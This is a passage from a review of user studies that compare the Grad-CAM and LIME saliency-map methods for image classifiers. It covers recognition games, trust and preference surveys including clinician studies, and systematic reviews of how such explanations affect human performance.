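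One remedy is to run two tests together. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) combines the pointing game with a test of whether a map marks regions that matter to the classifier. A map that passes only the second test suggests that the classifier has learned something effective but counterintuitive. Such a map would look bad if judged by the recognition score alone. However, researchers still use agreement with people as the main criterion. *AI-Generated Images* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated pictures, treats a method as the most understandable if its maps best match the regions that survey participants marked.

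Morrison and colleagues define a method as interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". In their game, the classifier always named the object correctly, so players could predict its answer just by recognising the object. The on-screen instructions also told them to guess the original image, not the classifier's answer.

The researchers acknowledge both points. They recommend adding misclassified photos and telling players to guess what the AI answered. This would turn the game into an output prediction test, so players would need a chance to learn how the classifier behaves. If the classifier mistakes a husky in snow for a wolf, a player who sees only snow has no reason to type "wolf" unless she has learned from earlier rounds that the classifier associates snow with wolves.

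### The case for games

Morrison and colleagues argue that a game produces good data because the best way to win is to give thoughtful answers. Researchers often check crowd workers' answers against one another, but that works poorly when the goal is to learn how different people interpret an explanation. Games can also attract people who wouldn't do paid crowd work. Of the 50 players, 80% found it clear how to play, and 70% said they would like to continue. The researchers paid everyone, though, so the study doesn't show that people would play for free.

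The wrong guesses may be more useful than the score. One player who saw LIME's top four fragments of broccoli guessed lettuce and spinach, which shows what those fragments conveyed and what they left out. With the snow classifier, repeated guesses like "polar bear" would reveal that it relies on snow as a shortcut, but the score would count them only as failures. Morrison and colleagues suggest analysing the guesses for such spurious patterns but leave this to future work.

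The paper lists several other limitations. The game has no multiplayer mode yet, so guessers never saw the hints that explainers chose, and nobody knows whether human hints would have worked better than those from Grad-CAM or LIME. There is also no accepted way to make a random version of a method, and the study tested only one classifier.

The choice of classifier could matter a lot. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding*, ran an earlier test of this kind with SHAP and three networks. According to Morrison and colleagues, recognition differed between the networks, and with Inception V3, a relative of GoogLeNet, people recognised very few images from the first five of 50 segments. Five segments are about a tenth of the image, comparable to one fragment in the game, where more than half of the players named the object from Grad-CAM's first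 fragment. However, the images in the earlier test showed complex scenes, so the choice of SHAP or Grad-CAM may not explain this difference.

A game can also make players depend on what an AI system does. In *Can You Explain That?* (2019), 69 crowd workers tried to identify a secret image using an AI system's answers to questions about it. Players who saw explanations of those answers won more often and with fewer questions than players who didn't. The score in such a game depends at least partly on whether players learn something about the system from the explanation.

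### Other recognition tests leave out LIME

Three other studies and the user study in *MorphoSHAP* show people only the parts of an image that a method ranks highest. *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2021) adapted Peek-a-boom, a game in which one player uncovers parts of a picture and another guesses what it shows. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (Dawoud, Samek and colleagues, 2023) uncovered regions in order of rank. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues) showed a single selection covering 5% of the photo.

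| Study | Sources of the visible regions | Grad-CAM against LIME? |
|---|---|---|
| Morrison and colleagues | Grad-CAM, LIME (feature visualisation shows artificial images instead) | Yes |
| Lu and colleagues | Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, two other gradient methods | No, Grad-CAM only |
| Dawoud and colleagues | Occlusion, layer-wise relevance propagation, ProtoPNet, human choices | No, neither method |
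| Müller and colleagues | Grad-CAM, XRAI, human gaze, human drawings | No, Grad-CAM only |
| *MorphoSHAP* | Grad-CAM, MorphoSHAP, two other variants of SHAP | No, Grad-CAM only |

The test by Lu and colleagues is by far the largest, with about 3,200 crowd workers, 300 photos of food and 950 of animals. Workers first saw the 5% of pixels that a method ranked highest and chose the object from a list. If they were wrong or unsure, they saw more. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy $a$ against the revealed share of the photo $r$:

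$$\text{AUC}=\sum_{i=2}^{n}\tfrac{1}{2}(r_i-r_{i-1})(a_i+a_{i-1})$$

A higher value means people recognised the object from less of the photo. Grad-CAM scored highest on both sets, with 0.64 for food and 0.75 for animals. Guided backpropagation scored 0.47 and 0.70, perhaps because people can recognise an animal from its outline more easily than they can a plate of food. The random baseline scored 0.33 and 0.35.

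Lu and colleagues think Grad-CAM did best because it reveals connected areas, while the other methods reveal scattered pixels. Its advantage may have had little to do with the network, a ResNet50. Revealing a random blob would have been a useful control, like the mismatched maps in *Eye into AI*.

The researchers then treat the crowd's scores as the ground truth for judging automated metrics. On one of these metrics, a variant of deletion that tracks the network's accuracy, Grad-CAM came last for food, slightly behind the random baseline. This metric also matched the crowd's scores least closely. That could mean that the metric is poor, or that Grad-CAM's patches show people the dish without covering everything the network used. The researchers point out that a network may recognise an aeroplane partly by the sky. A method that correctly marked the sky would score badly with the crowd, and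 a metric that rewarded the method for doing so would be judged poor.

The September 2026 study of *MorphoSHAP* gave every method the same visible area and let people choose from four classes or "not sure". They identified 91.7% of objects with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, and 85.6% and 81.6% with the other two methods. With roughly 240 trials per method, the gap between the first two is too small to mean much. The paper calls the task "forward simulation", which normally means predicting a model's output, but the question on the screen was "What is this object?" Readers could easily mistake the result for a test of output prediction.

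Grad-CAM had the highest recognition score in three separate studies. But when Shitole and colleagues asked people which of two partly covered photos the classifier would recognise more confidently, those using Grad-CAM barely did better than guessing. The studies used different people and photos, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the results are what we would expect if Grad-CAM is good at showing people an object and much less good at showing them how the classifier works.

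### Different regions can be equally recognisable

In the experiment by Dawoud and colleagues, 76 people registered and completed 3,836 rounds with 102 photos. The regions came from people who had marked the parts they found most useful for recognition, and from three explanation methods: occlusion, layer-wise relevance propagation and ProtoPNet. Occlusion, which is closely related to LIME, covers one patch at a time and measures how much the classifier's confidence falls. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. ProtoPNet is a network that compares parts of a photo with examples it has learned.

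People recognised 75% of the photos with occlusion, 84% with relevance propagation, 88% with ProtoPNet and 81% with the human choices. ProtoPNet could show more of each photo, so its lead is hard to interpret. The correlation with the human rankings was weak for relevance propagation and often close to zero or slightly negative for occlusion and ProtoPNet. People can evidently recognise an object from any of several parts of a photo, so a high recognition rate is poor evidence that a method has found the part the classifier used.

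Dawoud and colleagues also warn that showing only the top-ranked 10 to 15% of an image may hide "Clever Hans" behaviour, where a classifier gets the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, if the classifier uses both the wolf and the snow in a photo, the snow might never be shown.

### The winner can change with the photos

Müller and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with XRAI, which divides the photo into segments and ranks them by the importance of their pixels. People saw a label such as "lighthouse", then a photo with only 5% of it visible, and decided whether the two matched. In the harder of two experiments, with 24 participants, wrong labels always came from a similar category, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse.

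| Wrong answers | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|
| Objects (lighthouses, windmills) | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Indoor scenes (offices, dining rooms) | 6.0% | 16.2% |
| Landscapes (deserts, wheat fields) | 15.0% | 19.4% |

The differences were significant for objects and indoor scenes but not for landscapes. Grad-CAM often marked the base of a lighthouse and missed the more informative top. In dining rooms, it tended to mark the dishes on the table, while XRAI tended to mark uniform areas with clear edges, such as the seat of a chair.

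XRAI gets its scores from gradients, so its results can't substitute for LIME's. But both methods reveal segments that follow edges in the photo, and XRAI's poor results indoors show that such segments can be uninformative. Every photo in *Eye into AI* showed a single object, the one category in which XRAI beat Grad-CAM. LIME might have done even worse with photos of rooms, or XRAI's result might not apply to LIME at all. Either way, an 18-point lead on 39 photos of objects is weak evidence about other kinds of image.

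Müller and colleagues also gave the same fragments to the network, a ResNet-152. For indoor scenes, its five most likely answers never included the correct class, whichever method had chosen the fragment. People using Grad-CAM got 94% of these scenes right. Their task was easier, since they only had to accept or reject one label while the network had to choose from 365 classes, and the black mask was probably unlike anything in the network's training photos. But people also know that plates on a table suggest a dining room, and they can use that knowledge without understanding how the network reached its answer.

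The researchers say their study can't show whether saliency maps are useful. A group without explanations would have seen the whole photo and done better than everyone else, because hiding 95% of a picture makes it harder to recognise. *Eye into AI* has the same limitation, since anyone who saw the full photo would have named the parrot at once.

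## Surveys of preference, trust and perceived usefulness

In surveys of which map people like or trust more, Grad-CAM usually beats LIME, though often by very little. The clearest results come from ten people who looked at photos of LEGO bricks and 26 clinicians who looked at chest scans. Most of these surveys have no right answer, so a participant can prefer a map without having learned anything true about the classifier. The researchers who introduced the two methods did know what participants in their image experiments ought to conclude, but neither team tested the other's method.

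### The tests published with the methods

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME would make people distrust the wolf classifier that relies on snow. The 27 participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. The classifier was right on eight of the ten photos, but it misclassified a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Before and after seeing the LIME maps, the students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background.

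Ribeiro and colleagues report no significance test for the rise from 12 to 25 students who named the snow, or for the fall from 10 to 3 who trusted the classifier. But their counts are enough to bound the p-values of an exact McNemar test, which uses only the students who changed their answer. Depending on how many changed in each direction, the p-value is always below 0.003 for the snow and between 0.02 and 0.09 for trust. So there is strong evidence that more students noticed the snow, but weaker evidence that fewer trusted the classifier.

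Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with another method in a separate experiment, but only on text. Crowd workers, 100 for each version of the task, saw the words that mattered most to two classifiers of Christian and atheist writing and were asked which classifier would do better in the real world. They chose correctly more often with LIME than with a "greedy" method that removes the most influential words until the classifier's answer changes. This result may not carry over to photos, because people can understand a highlighted word on its own but often can't do the same with a superpixel.

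Selvaraju and colleagues ran two tests of Guided Grad-CAM on Mechanical Turk. In the first, 43 workers saw maps of photos that contained two kinds of object, and said which of the two each map showed. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone, compared with about 50% for guessing. Guided backpropagation draws almost the same picture whichever class it is supposed to explain, and with only 90 combinations of photo and class, a score somewhat below 50% could be chance. The 17-point gap suggests that the Grad-CAM heatmap adds information about the class, though workers who saw it still scored only about 11 points above guessing.

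In the same test, workers scored 53.33% with deconvolution, an older method that also produces fine line drawings. They did worse with guided backpropagation, although Selvaraju and colleagues considered it "more aesthetically pleasing". This is an early hint that a more attractive map can be less informative, but the researchers relied on their own taste and didn't ask the workers which drawings they liked.

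In their second test, about trust, Selvaraju and colleagues used two networks, VGG-16 (79.09% mean average precision on the photo collection) and AlexNet (69.20%). They kept only photos that both networks had classified correctly, and showed 54 workers one map from each network. The workers rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to 2, where 2 means that VGG-16 is clearly more reliable. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

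The paper gives no significance test for this gap of 0.27 or measure of how much the ratings varied. Workers also favoured the better network by a full point with guided backpropagation, which poorly reflects what a network's upper layers have learned. The same network was the right answer every time, as in the later tests by Zhang and colleagues, so workers could have chosen correctly just by preferring how its maps looked.

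The Grad-CAM paper has a counterpart to the snow test, but without participants. The researchers trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses using photos from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network had learned a gender stereotype. After the researchers balanced the training photos, accuracy on new photos rose from 82% to 90%. The researchers read these maps themselves, so the example shows that Grad-CAM can help experts who built the classifier and are looking for a fault. Nobody has counted how many students notice the problem when shown the same maps, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the snow.

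### Crowd surveys that include both methods

Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel (2020) compared the two methods in *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods*, using a network that lists the LEGO bricks visible in a photo. Ten people answered ten questions each. For each question, they saw a photo with a Grad-CAM map and a LIME map, and picked the map that made them trust the system more. They chose Grad-CAM 80% of the time.

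The paper reports no significance test and says that its evaluation "was not formal". One person's ten choices are probably similar to each other, and a rough 95% interval that allows for this runs from about 65% to 95%. So chance is unlikely to explain the result, even with ten people.

It's less clear what the votes measured. Cian and colleagues hid the network's answers so that right and wrong answers wouldn't sway the vote. But the network could recognise 85 kinds of brick, and participants who didn't know which brick a map was supposed to explain couldn't tell whether it marked the right one. The LIME maps showed the 40 superpixels with the highest weights, and participants might have judged them differently if they had shown only five or ten.

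A larger survey found no such clear winner. Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, tested their own method against Grad-CAM and LIME on photos of celebrities' faces. Their method marks a small set of superpixels that is enough for the classifier to give the same answer. It also changes the photo until the answer changes, and lists what it had to add, such as makeup or a fringe.

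The participants were 200 crowd workers with jobs in information technology, 100 in each of two surveys. In each of 24 rounds, they read the classifier's answer, for instance that the photo shows a smiling young man, and rated how useful an explanation was. They then saw a second explanation and rated how much it added. The researchers' method had a slight advantage, mostly because of the part that lists changes. The part that marks superpixels did about as well as Grad-CAM. The ratings appear only in a bar chart with standard errors, and the paper reports no test of Grad-CAM against LIME.

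To make the comparison fair, Luss and colleagues limited LIME to as many superpixels as their own method used. On these faces, their method used 16 of 200 superpixels on average, while LIME without the limit used 75. They noticed that participants found explanations with few superpixels less useful. LIME might therefore have earned higher ratings without the limit, although participants might also have disliked a map that marks more than a third of a face.

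The third survey, *How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020), tested Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that produces more compact heatmaps, so it is only indirect evidence about Grad-CAM. In four studies, 455 crowd workers in total compared explanations of classifiers for images, text, sound and heartbeat recordings. For each of 15 photos, participants in the image study saw the classifier's answer and two explanations, and chose the better explanation.

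| Explanation of an image | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Similar training photos | 89.6% ± 2.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% ± 4.5 |
| LIME | 47.7% ± 4.5 |
| Plain gradient map | 39.4% ± 4.3 |
| Anchor (superpixels that fix the answer) | 38.9% ± 4.3 |
| SHAP | 33.7% ± 4.3 |

These figures combine each method's comparisons with all five alternatives, and the paper doesn't report how often Grad-CAM++ beat LIME directly. The 3.1-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true difference could easily be zero. Both methods did better against other maps than the table suggests, because a fifth of their comparisons were with the training photos, which nearly always won. If each method lost nine in ten of those, Grad-CAM++ won about 61% of its other comparisons and LIME about 57%.

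Participants liked LIME best for text, choosing it in 70.4% of its comparisons. Jeyakumar and colleagues think this is partly because words are natural units of meaning, while LIME has to divide a photo into superpixels first. They found it hard to choose a segmentation that worked well, and the maps still changed from run to run. If they are right, people may object more to the superpixels than to how LIME estimates their importance.

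Two of the earlier experiments also found small differences. The crowd workers who predicted a classifier's answers in 2022 ranked Grad-CAM a little above LIME, but the difference was not significant. The trust and satisfaction ratings that Kares and colleagues collected in 2025 were almost the same for both methods.

### What clinicians preferred

The most relevant survey for medicine is *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues, 2024). In it, 26 clinicians, eight of them radiologists, viewed maps from classifiers that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and COVID-19 on CT scans. Most had more than ten years of medical experience, but 16 had never used an AI tool for medical images and only four already knew about explainable AI. They rated each method from 1 to 5 and then said which they preferred.

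| Number of clinicians who | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the method | 19 | 6 |
| Rated its comprehensibility 4 or 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Rated its comprehensibility below 3 | 5 | 6 |

Ihongbe and colleagues report only counts, with no significance tests. A sign test on the 25 people who stated a preference gives a p-value of about 0.015, and the 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer Grad-CAM runs from 57% to 89%. These clinicians therefore probably preferred Grad-CAM, but the size of that preference is unclear.

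The ratings are much closer than the votes, as one would expect if many people found Grad-CAM slightly better. Someone who would give both methods a 3 still has to pick one, and if most people lean the same way, a tiny difference in quality produces a large majority. The same effect could explain why the LEGO survey, which also made people choose, has such a lopsided result while surveys with separate ratings show almost no difference. An 80% vote therefore doesn't show that one method is far better.

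Some of the figures should be read with caution. For comprehensibility, 22 people gave Grad-CAM a 3 or higher and five gave it less, for a total of 27. For usefulness, six clinicians rated Grad-CAM below 3, while nine rated LIME "less than 2". These are different cut-offs, and on this scale "less than 2" can only mean a score of 1. The paper also lists "Great explanation and detail" among the reasons for low scores, so either the comment is in the wrong place or a participant read the scale backwards.

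More seriously, the clinicians may have compared two classifiers as well as two methods. According to the text, Ihongbe and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to MobileNetV2 and LIME to ResNet-101, although their example pictures show both methods for both diseases. If the text is right, some of the preference could come from differences in the image regions each network relied on.

According to the abstract, Grad-CAM was also superior on trust, but the published answers about trust cover both methods together. After seeing the maps, 11 clinicians trusted AI diagnosis more, 12 were unsure and three felt the same as before.

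Since then, one small study, *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025), has had a radiologist with more than ten years of experience rate both methods. The radiologist scored explanations of 60 chest X-rays from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). Every method, including Grad-CAM and LIME, received mostly 0s. The radiologist noted that the maps often marked clear parts of the lungs or areas outside them.

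This is a bad result for the clinical use of such maps, but a clinical relevance score can't show whether the maps were wrong or the classifier really relied on something outside the lungs. One radiologist's opinion is also weak evidence of what others would think.

Clinicians are more often surveyed about Grad-CAM but not LIME. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, five gastroenterologists gave their views on Grad-CAM and four newer kinds of explanation. Three were positive about Grad-CAM, one had mixed feelings and one was negative. They found its heatmaps easy to read, and several wanted explanations to be as simple as possible. But each had a different preference, and one wanted no explanations at all.

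Many medical studies collect no feedback from clinicians. *Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that most work on explainability in this field takes a technical perspective and leaves clinicians out. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies of fetal ultrasound. Grad-CAM or a related method appears in 48 of them. Only 22 measured faithfulness, and only four of those had evidence from users that the explanations improved clinicians' decisions or helped them trust the AI to the right degree.

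### Why people can prefer a map that misleads them

In the snow test, Ribeiro and colleagues counted it as a success for LIME when people stopped trusting a classifier that the researchers knew was bad. In the LEGO survey, by contrast, Cian and colleagues took increased trust in the network as a success for Grad-CAM, despite good reasons to doubt the network. It often responded to the background or to all the bricks at once, and it got 84.71% of its decisions right about whether a photo contained a given kind of brick. A program that always answered "no" would get at least 88% right, because no photo contained more than ten of the 85 kinds.

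That figure makes the network look worse than it was, because the researchers had trained it to treat a missed brick as 22 times as bad as a false alarm. Even so, a map that exposed the network's weaknesses should have lowered people's trust, and would therefore have lost the vote in the LEGO survey.

People also tend to like maps that agree with their own view of the picture, so they may prefer a map that marks an aeroplane to one that correctly marks the sky around it. Jeyakumar and colleagues call this an "ironic downside" of such methods and warn that their results show which explanations appeal to laypeople, not which are superior.

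Their most popular explanation, similar training photos, won nine out of ten comparisons. In the 2021 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, however, similar photos helped lay users only a little on ImageNet and not at all on dog breeds. This isn't a strict comparison because the two studies used different methods to choose photos, but it suggests that people can strongly prefer an explanation that helps them little or not at all.

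A rating scale doesn't solve the problem, even if it asks about understanding. The top answer in the survey by Luss and colleagues was that the explanation "helps me completely understand what features the system used", but nobody checked whether the people who chose it could name those features. When the researchers gave the classifier only the regions that LIME or Grad-CAM had marked, it repeated its original answer for 30% of the faces. Hiding most of a face may confuse any classifier, so this figure doesn't prove that the maps were wrong. But participants had no way of knowing how much the maps left out, and they could have given a high rating whether or not the maps were right.

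The choice of images and settings also matters more in a survey than in a test with right answers. Jeyakumar and colleagues picked their photos at random, which is good practice. They also tuned every method to show it at its best, which is fair to the methods but means that people voted on LIME maps that a user with the default settings might never see. Ihongbe and colleagues used only four example cases for each disease, so one map that marks an implausible part of the lung could change several votes.

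Trust can also rise whether or not the AI is right. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global* reports on an experiment in which 220 physicians read chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. They tended to trust both correct and incorrect advice more quickly when it came with a local explanation, meaning one about the particular X-ray. The news report doesn't compare Grad-CAM with LIME, but both methods produce local explanations. A higher trust rating is a warning sign if the map makes doctors accept wrong advice faster.

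### The case for asking people what they like

Some researchers think studies should collect opinions. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a qualitative study with cardiovascular healthcare professionals, argues that explanations should be judged subjectively and by standards specific to the field, and recommends interviewing the people who would use the system. A researcher who designs a guessing game for crowd workers may not know what evidence counts in a diagnosis, as a cardiologist does. Trust also matters in practice, because a faithful map is useless if doctors won't use it. Ribeiro and colleagues argued in 2016 that people won't use a model they don't trust.

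The comments in the survey by Ihongbe and colleagues support this view better than the ratings do. Half of the clinicians said Grad-CAM's colours made the scan harder to read, and some pointed out that colour-blind users would struggle. They worried that LIME's greyed-out areas could hide important details. Fifteen wanted a written explanation next to the map. A test of prediction accuracy would probably have missed these concerns. Developers can act on them at once, for example by letting doctors switch the overlay off or choose other colours.

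These are mostly complaints about the display, though. Clinicians can judge a display by looking at it, but they can't judge that way whether a map is right about the classifier. A radiologist's experience helps her see that a marked area is medically implausible, but it doesn't tell her whether the classifier used that area. It therefore seems reasonable to let users choose between maps that have done equally well in a test with known right answers, but not to let their preference replace the test.

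A trust survey can also test whether people trust a classifier less when it is wrong. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, three specialists in blood diseases rated 150 Grad-CAM maps, 50 each, on statements such as "Seeing Grad-CAM increases my trust in the prediction". The researchers deliberately included wrong predictions and hid the true labels until the specialists had finished rating. Comparing trust in right and wrong predictions is much more informative than an average rating. The study did not include LIME, and because no two specialists saw the same image, it can't show whether they would have agreed.

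## Systematic reviews of saliency-map user studies

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, excluding surveys of trust and preference. The maps improved performance in some studies, but more studies found no effect, and a sizeable minority found that people did worse. Müller also concluded that the choice of explanation method had "surprisingly little impact", but very few of the 68 studies compared Grad-CAM with LIME, and in most of the studies that found no difference between methods, the maps didn't help at all. If the conclusion does hold for these two methods, most of the disagreement between user studies could be noise.

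### How Müller chose and counted the studies

Müller searched four databases in February 2024 and followed citations from the resulting papers. Of the 52 publications, 22 came from following citations and 14 from the database search.

To be included in Müller's review, a study had to compare real saliency maps from a real neural network with something else and measure what people did, such as how accurately they answered or how often they agreed with the AI. Müller set no minimum standard of quality, to keep the range of studies wide. Only 36 of the 68 included studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance.

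Of the 68 studies, 47 compared saliency maps with a baseline without explanations:

| Outcome | Studies | Share of the 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Maps helped | 26 | 55% |
| Maps made no difference | 33 | 70% |
| Maps made people worse | 14 | 30% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one study can have several outcomes. A study in which maps helped in one of six conditions counts as much as one in which they always helped, and Müller warns against reading much into the percentages.

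The 68 studies also overlap. Four come from the HIVE paper, three from Colin and colleagues, and three from the CRAFT paper, which uses the same three settings as Colin and colleagues. Müller records benefits by study rather than by method, so the leaf experiment by Colin and colleagues counts as a success for saliency maps even though Grad-CAM's gain was not significant.

Müller did not calculate a pooled effect size, so a small study that missed a real effect looks the same as a large one that ruled one out. Kares and colleagues found a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations between Grad-CAM and LIME. An experiment with 30 people per group would miss a gap of that size more than a third of the time, so many of the null results may come from small samples.

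### Why the choice of method seemed to matter little

Müller's own counts seem to contradict the conclusion. Of the 27 studies that compared versions of saliency maps, 18 found a difference in performance. Individual studies also found the explanation method to be influential more often than any other factor.

Müller gives little weight to the apparent effect of the saliency method for two reasons. Almost 80% of the studies varied the method, so it had more chances than any other factor to show an effect. The differences were also most prominent in recognition tests, which differ greatly from how people use saliency maps.

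Sorting the 27 studies by task supports the second reason. All seven recognition tests found a difference. Of the other 20 studies, 11 found a difference and nine found none, and some of those 11 varied the quality of the maps or how they were drawn rather than the method.

The nine null results are weaker evidence than they look, because none shows two methods helping people equally. In six of them, the maps did not improve on the baseline, and two methods that both fail to help will look alike. Two more had no baseline without explanations, and the last compared two ways of drawing a map.

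Müller similarly explains that a map's accuracy makes little difference if the task doesn't depend on which parts of the image the network used. In an experiment by Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), people estimated ages from photos of faces, and neither normal nor distorted maps changed their accuracy. The participants presumably knew where to look but not how to estimate an age from wrinkles.

The choice of saliency method can matter a lot when people need information about location. Achtibat and colleagues (2023) asked people whether a classifier had relied on a flaw in its data, such as an irrelevant mark on the photos. Grad-CAM helped them, but people using integrated gradients did no better than chance. In an experiment on finding faults in products, people did worse with misplaced highlights than with none. Müller excluded this experiment from the review because the highlights were simulated.

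### Few of the studies compared Grad-CAM with LIME

Grad-CAM appears in 39 of the 68 studies and LIME in only seven. One of those seven, the snow test by Ribeiro and colleagues, did not include Grad-CAM. Neither did another, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain* (Knapič, Malhi and colleagues, 2021), which compared LIME with SHAP and a third method on images from a swallowed capsule camera. At most five studies could therefore have compared Grad-CAM with LIME.

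Khadivpour and colleagues compared Grad-CAM and LIME, but their participants always saw a second explanation as well, which could have hidden a real difference. Müller includes only this one of the direct comparisons in the earlier sections. The 2025 experiments came too late for the review, and the surveys did not meet its criteria. *Eye into AI* and the 2023 experiment by Zhang, Yang and Li seem to meet the criteria but are missing. Müller acknowledges that the search may have missed some studies.

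*Towards a Reliable Evaluation of Local Interpretation Methods* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2021), also included in the review, compared Grad-CAM with Mask and RISE, two methods that resemble LIME because they alter the image and record how the classifier responds. RISE hides random parts of the image, as LIME does, but it averages the masks, weighted by the class score, instead of fitting a linear model. No method did best on all three criteria: agreement with the regions people chose, how well people could name the object from part of the map, and how well the map separated two objects in one photo.

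### What mattered more than the method

Müller found clearer patterns when comparing tasks. Maps often helped with tasks about the AI, most consistently when people had to find a fault. For instance, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked people whether they would recommend a classifier for sale. Maps made people less likely to recommend one that had learned a misleading shortcut, although people did not reject it completely.

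When the task was about the image, such as naming a bird or diagnosing a disease, saliency maps rarely helped. The main exception was teaching, where people who saw maps while learning to tell similar categories apart did better on a later test.

Müller admits that the boundary between "image" and "AI" tasks is blurry. In both the Nguyen et al. and HIVE studies, participants judged whether a classifier's prediction was right, but Müller puts the task under "image" for the first study and "AI" for the second.

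The second factor is whether the AI is right, which "strongly modulated the outcomes" according to the journal version of the review (2025). In tasks about the AI, maps mostly helped when it was wrong. Yang and colleagues (2021) suggest that people expect a classifier to classify an image correctly if they find it easy themselves. Maps helped their participants predict the classifier's mistakes on familiar images but made them worse at predicting its correct answers.

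The pattern reversed when people had to judge the image itself. In a study by Sayres and colleagues (2019), doctors graded photos for diabetic eye disease with the help of maps made with integrated gradients. The maps improved the doctors' accuracy only when the AI was right, and led them to diagnose disease in healthy eyes.

The results also depended on what researchers compared the maps with. Müller counts the crowd experiment by Lu and colleagues as showing a benefit of saliency maps because people recognised more from the marked pixels than from random ones. Nguyen and colleagues used a harder baseline, the classifier's answer with its confidence score, and Müller counts their study as showing no benefit.

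Ordinary saliency maps did worse in 19 of the 25 studies that compared them with extended maps or other kinds of explanation. Researchers often design such studies to show the advantages of a new method, so this count probably overstates how weak ordinary maps are.

### Could these factors explain the conflict over Grad-CAM and LIME?

Differences in task, AI accuracy and baseline can explain much of the disagreement between studies about whether saliency maps help. They explain less about whether Grad-CAM or LIME is better, because a direct comparison normally uses the same task and classifier for both. A factor can change the difference between the two methods only if it affects one more than the other, so a shared baseline can't change it.

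| Experiment | Task is about | Photos the classifier got right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kares and colleagues | The classifier | Probably most | Grad-CAM slightly ahead |
| Labarta and colleagues | The classifier | Half | Grad-CAM ahead by 6 points |
| Khadivpour and colleagues | The classifier | Half | No clear difference |
| Morrison and colleagues | The image | All | Grad-CAM ahead on the first fragment |

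Müller's division into tasks about the AI and tasks about the image doesn't explain these results, since Grad-CAM leads in both groups, but smaller differences between tasks might. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Arora and colleagues in which the conditions didn't differ when people predicted a classifier's output, but did when people had to change the input so that the classifier's answer changed. Output prediction could have hidden a difference between Grad-CAM and LIME in the same way, though their experiment used text.

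The share of photos that the classifier gets right is a better candidate. In the experiment by Labarta and colleagues, people did better with Grad-CAM when the classifier was right but better with LIME when it was wrong. If the classifier had been right on only a third of the photos, as in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the same people would have scored 54% with Grad-CAM and 53% with LIME. If it had been right on less than 29%, they would have scored higher with LIME.

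The choice of photos alone could therefore produce a clear win for Grad-CAM, a tie or a win for LIME. This calculation relies on one experiment, in which each person judged only four photos per method. It also can't explain why Khadivpour and colleagues found no difference, because the classifier was right on half the photos in both experiments.

### What the wider reviews add

Müller's review says nothing about trust or about how well people feel they understand a classifier. Rong and colleagues cover both in their survey of 97 papers from nine conference series, which includes explanations for text and tables as well as images. They sorted the results of papers that compared explanations with no explanation:

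| What the papers measured | Papers with a positive effect | Papers with no effect, a negative one or mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 9 | 9 |
| How well people felt they understood | 8 | 3 |
| How well people did on a test of understanding | 8 | 7 |

Some papers appear in both columns, including four that tested understanding. Explanations more often made people feel that they understood than reliably improved their test results. Kares and colleagues found the same kind of overconfidence in 2025.

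Rong and colleagues also cite work by Chromik and colleagues, in which people rated their own understanding lower after being asked to apply it. A survey that asks people which map is clearer, without testing them, may therefore question them when they are most overconfident. Like Müller, Rong and colleagues count papers rather than measure effects, and they don't report separate results for Grad-CAM and LIME.

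The most recent synthesis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), pooled 33 studies from 27 articles in which people made decisions with or without an AI's help. An AI prediction with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). The explanation added only 0.09 standard deviations compared with the prediction alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If people's scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the explanation would add about 1.4 points.

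Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study for risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment and selective reporting. The added effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. Müller didn't screen studies for quality, so some of the benefits in that review may also come from weak designs.

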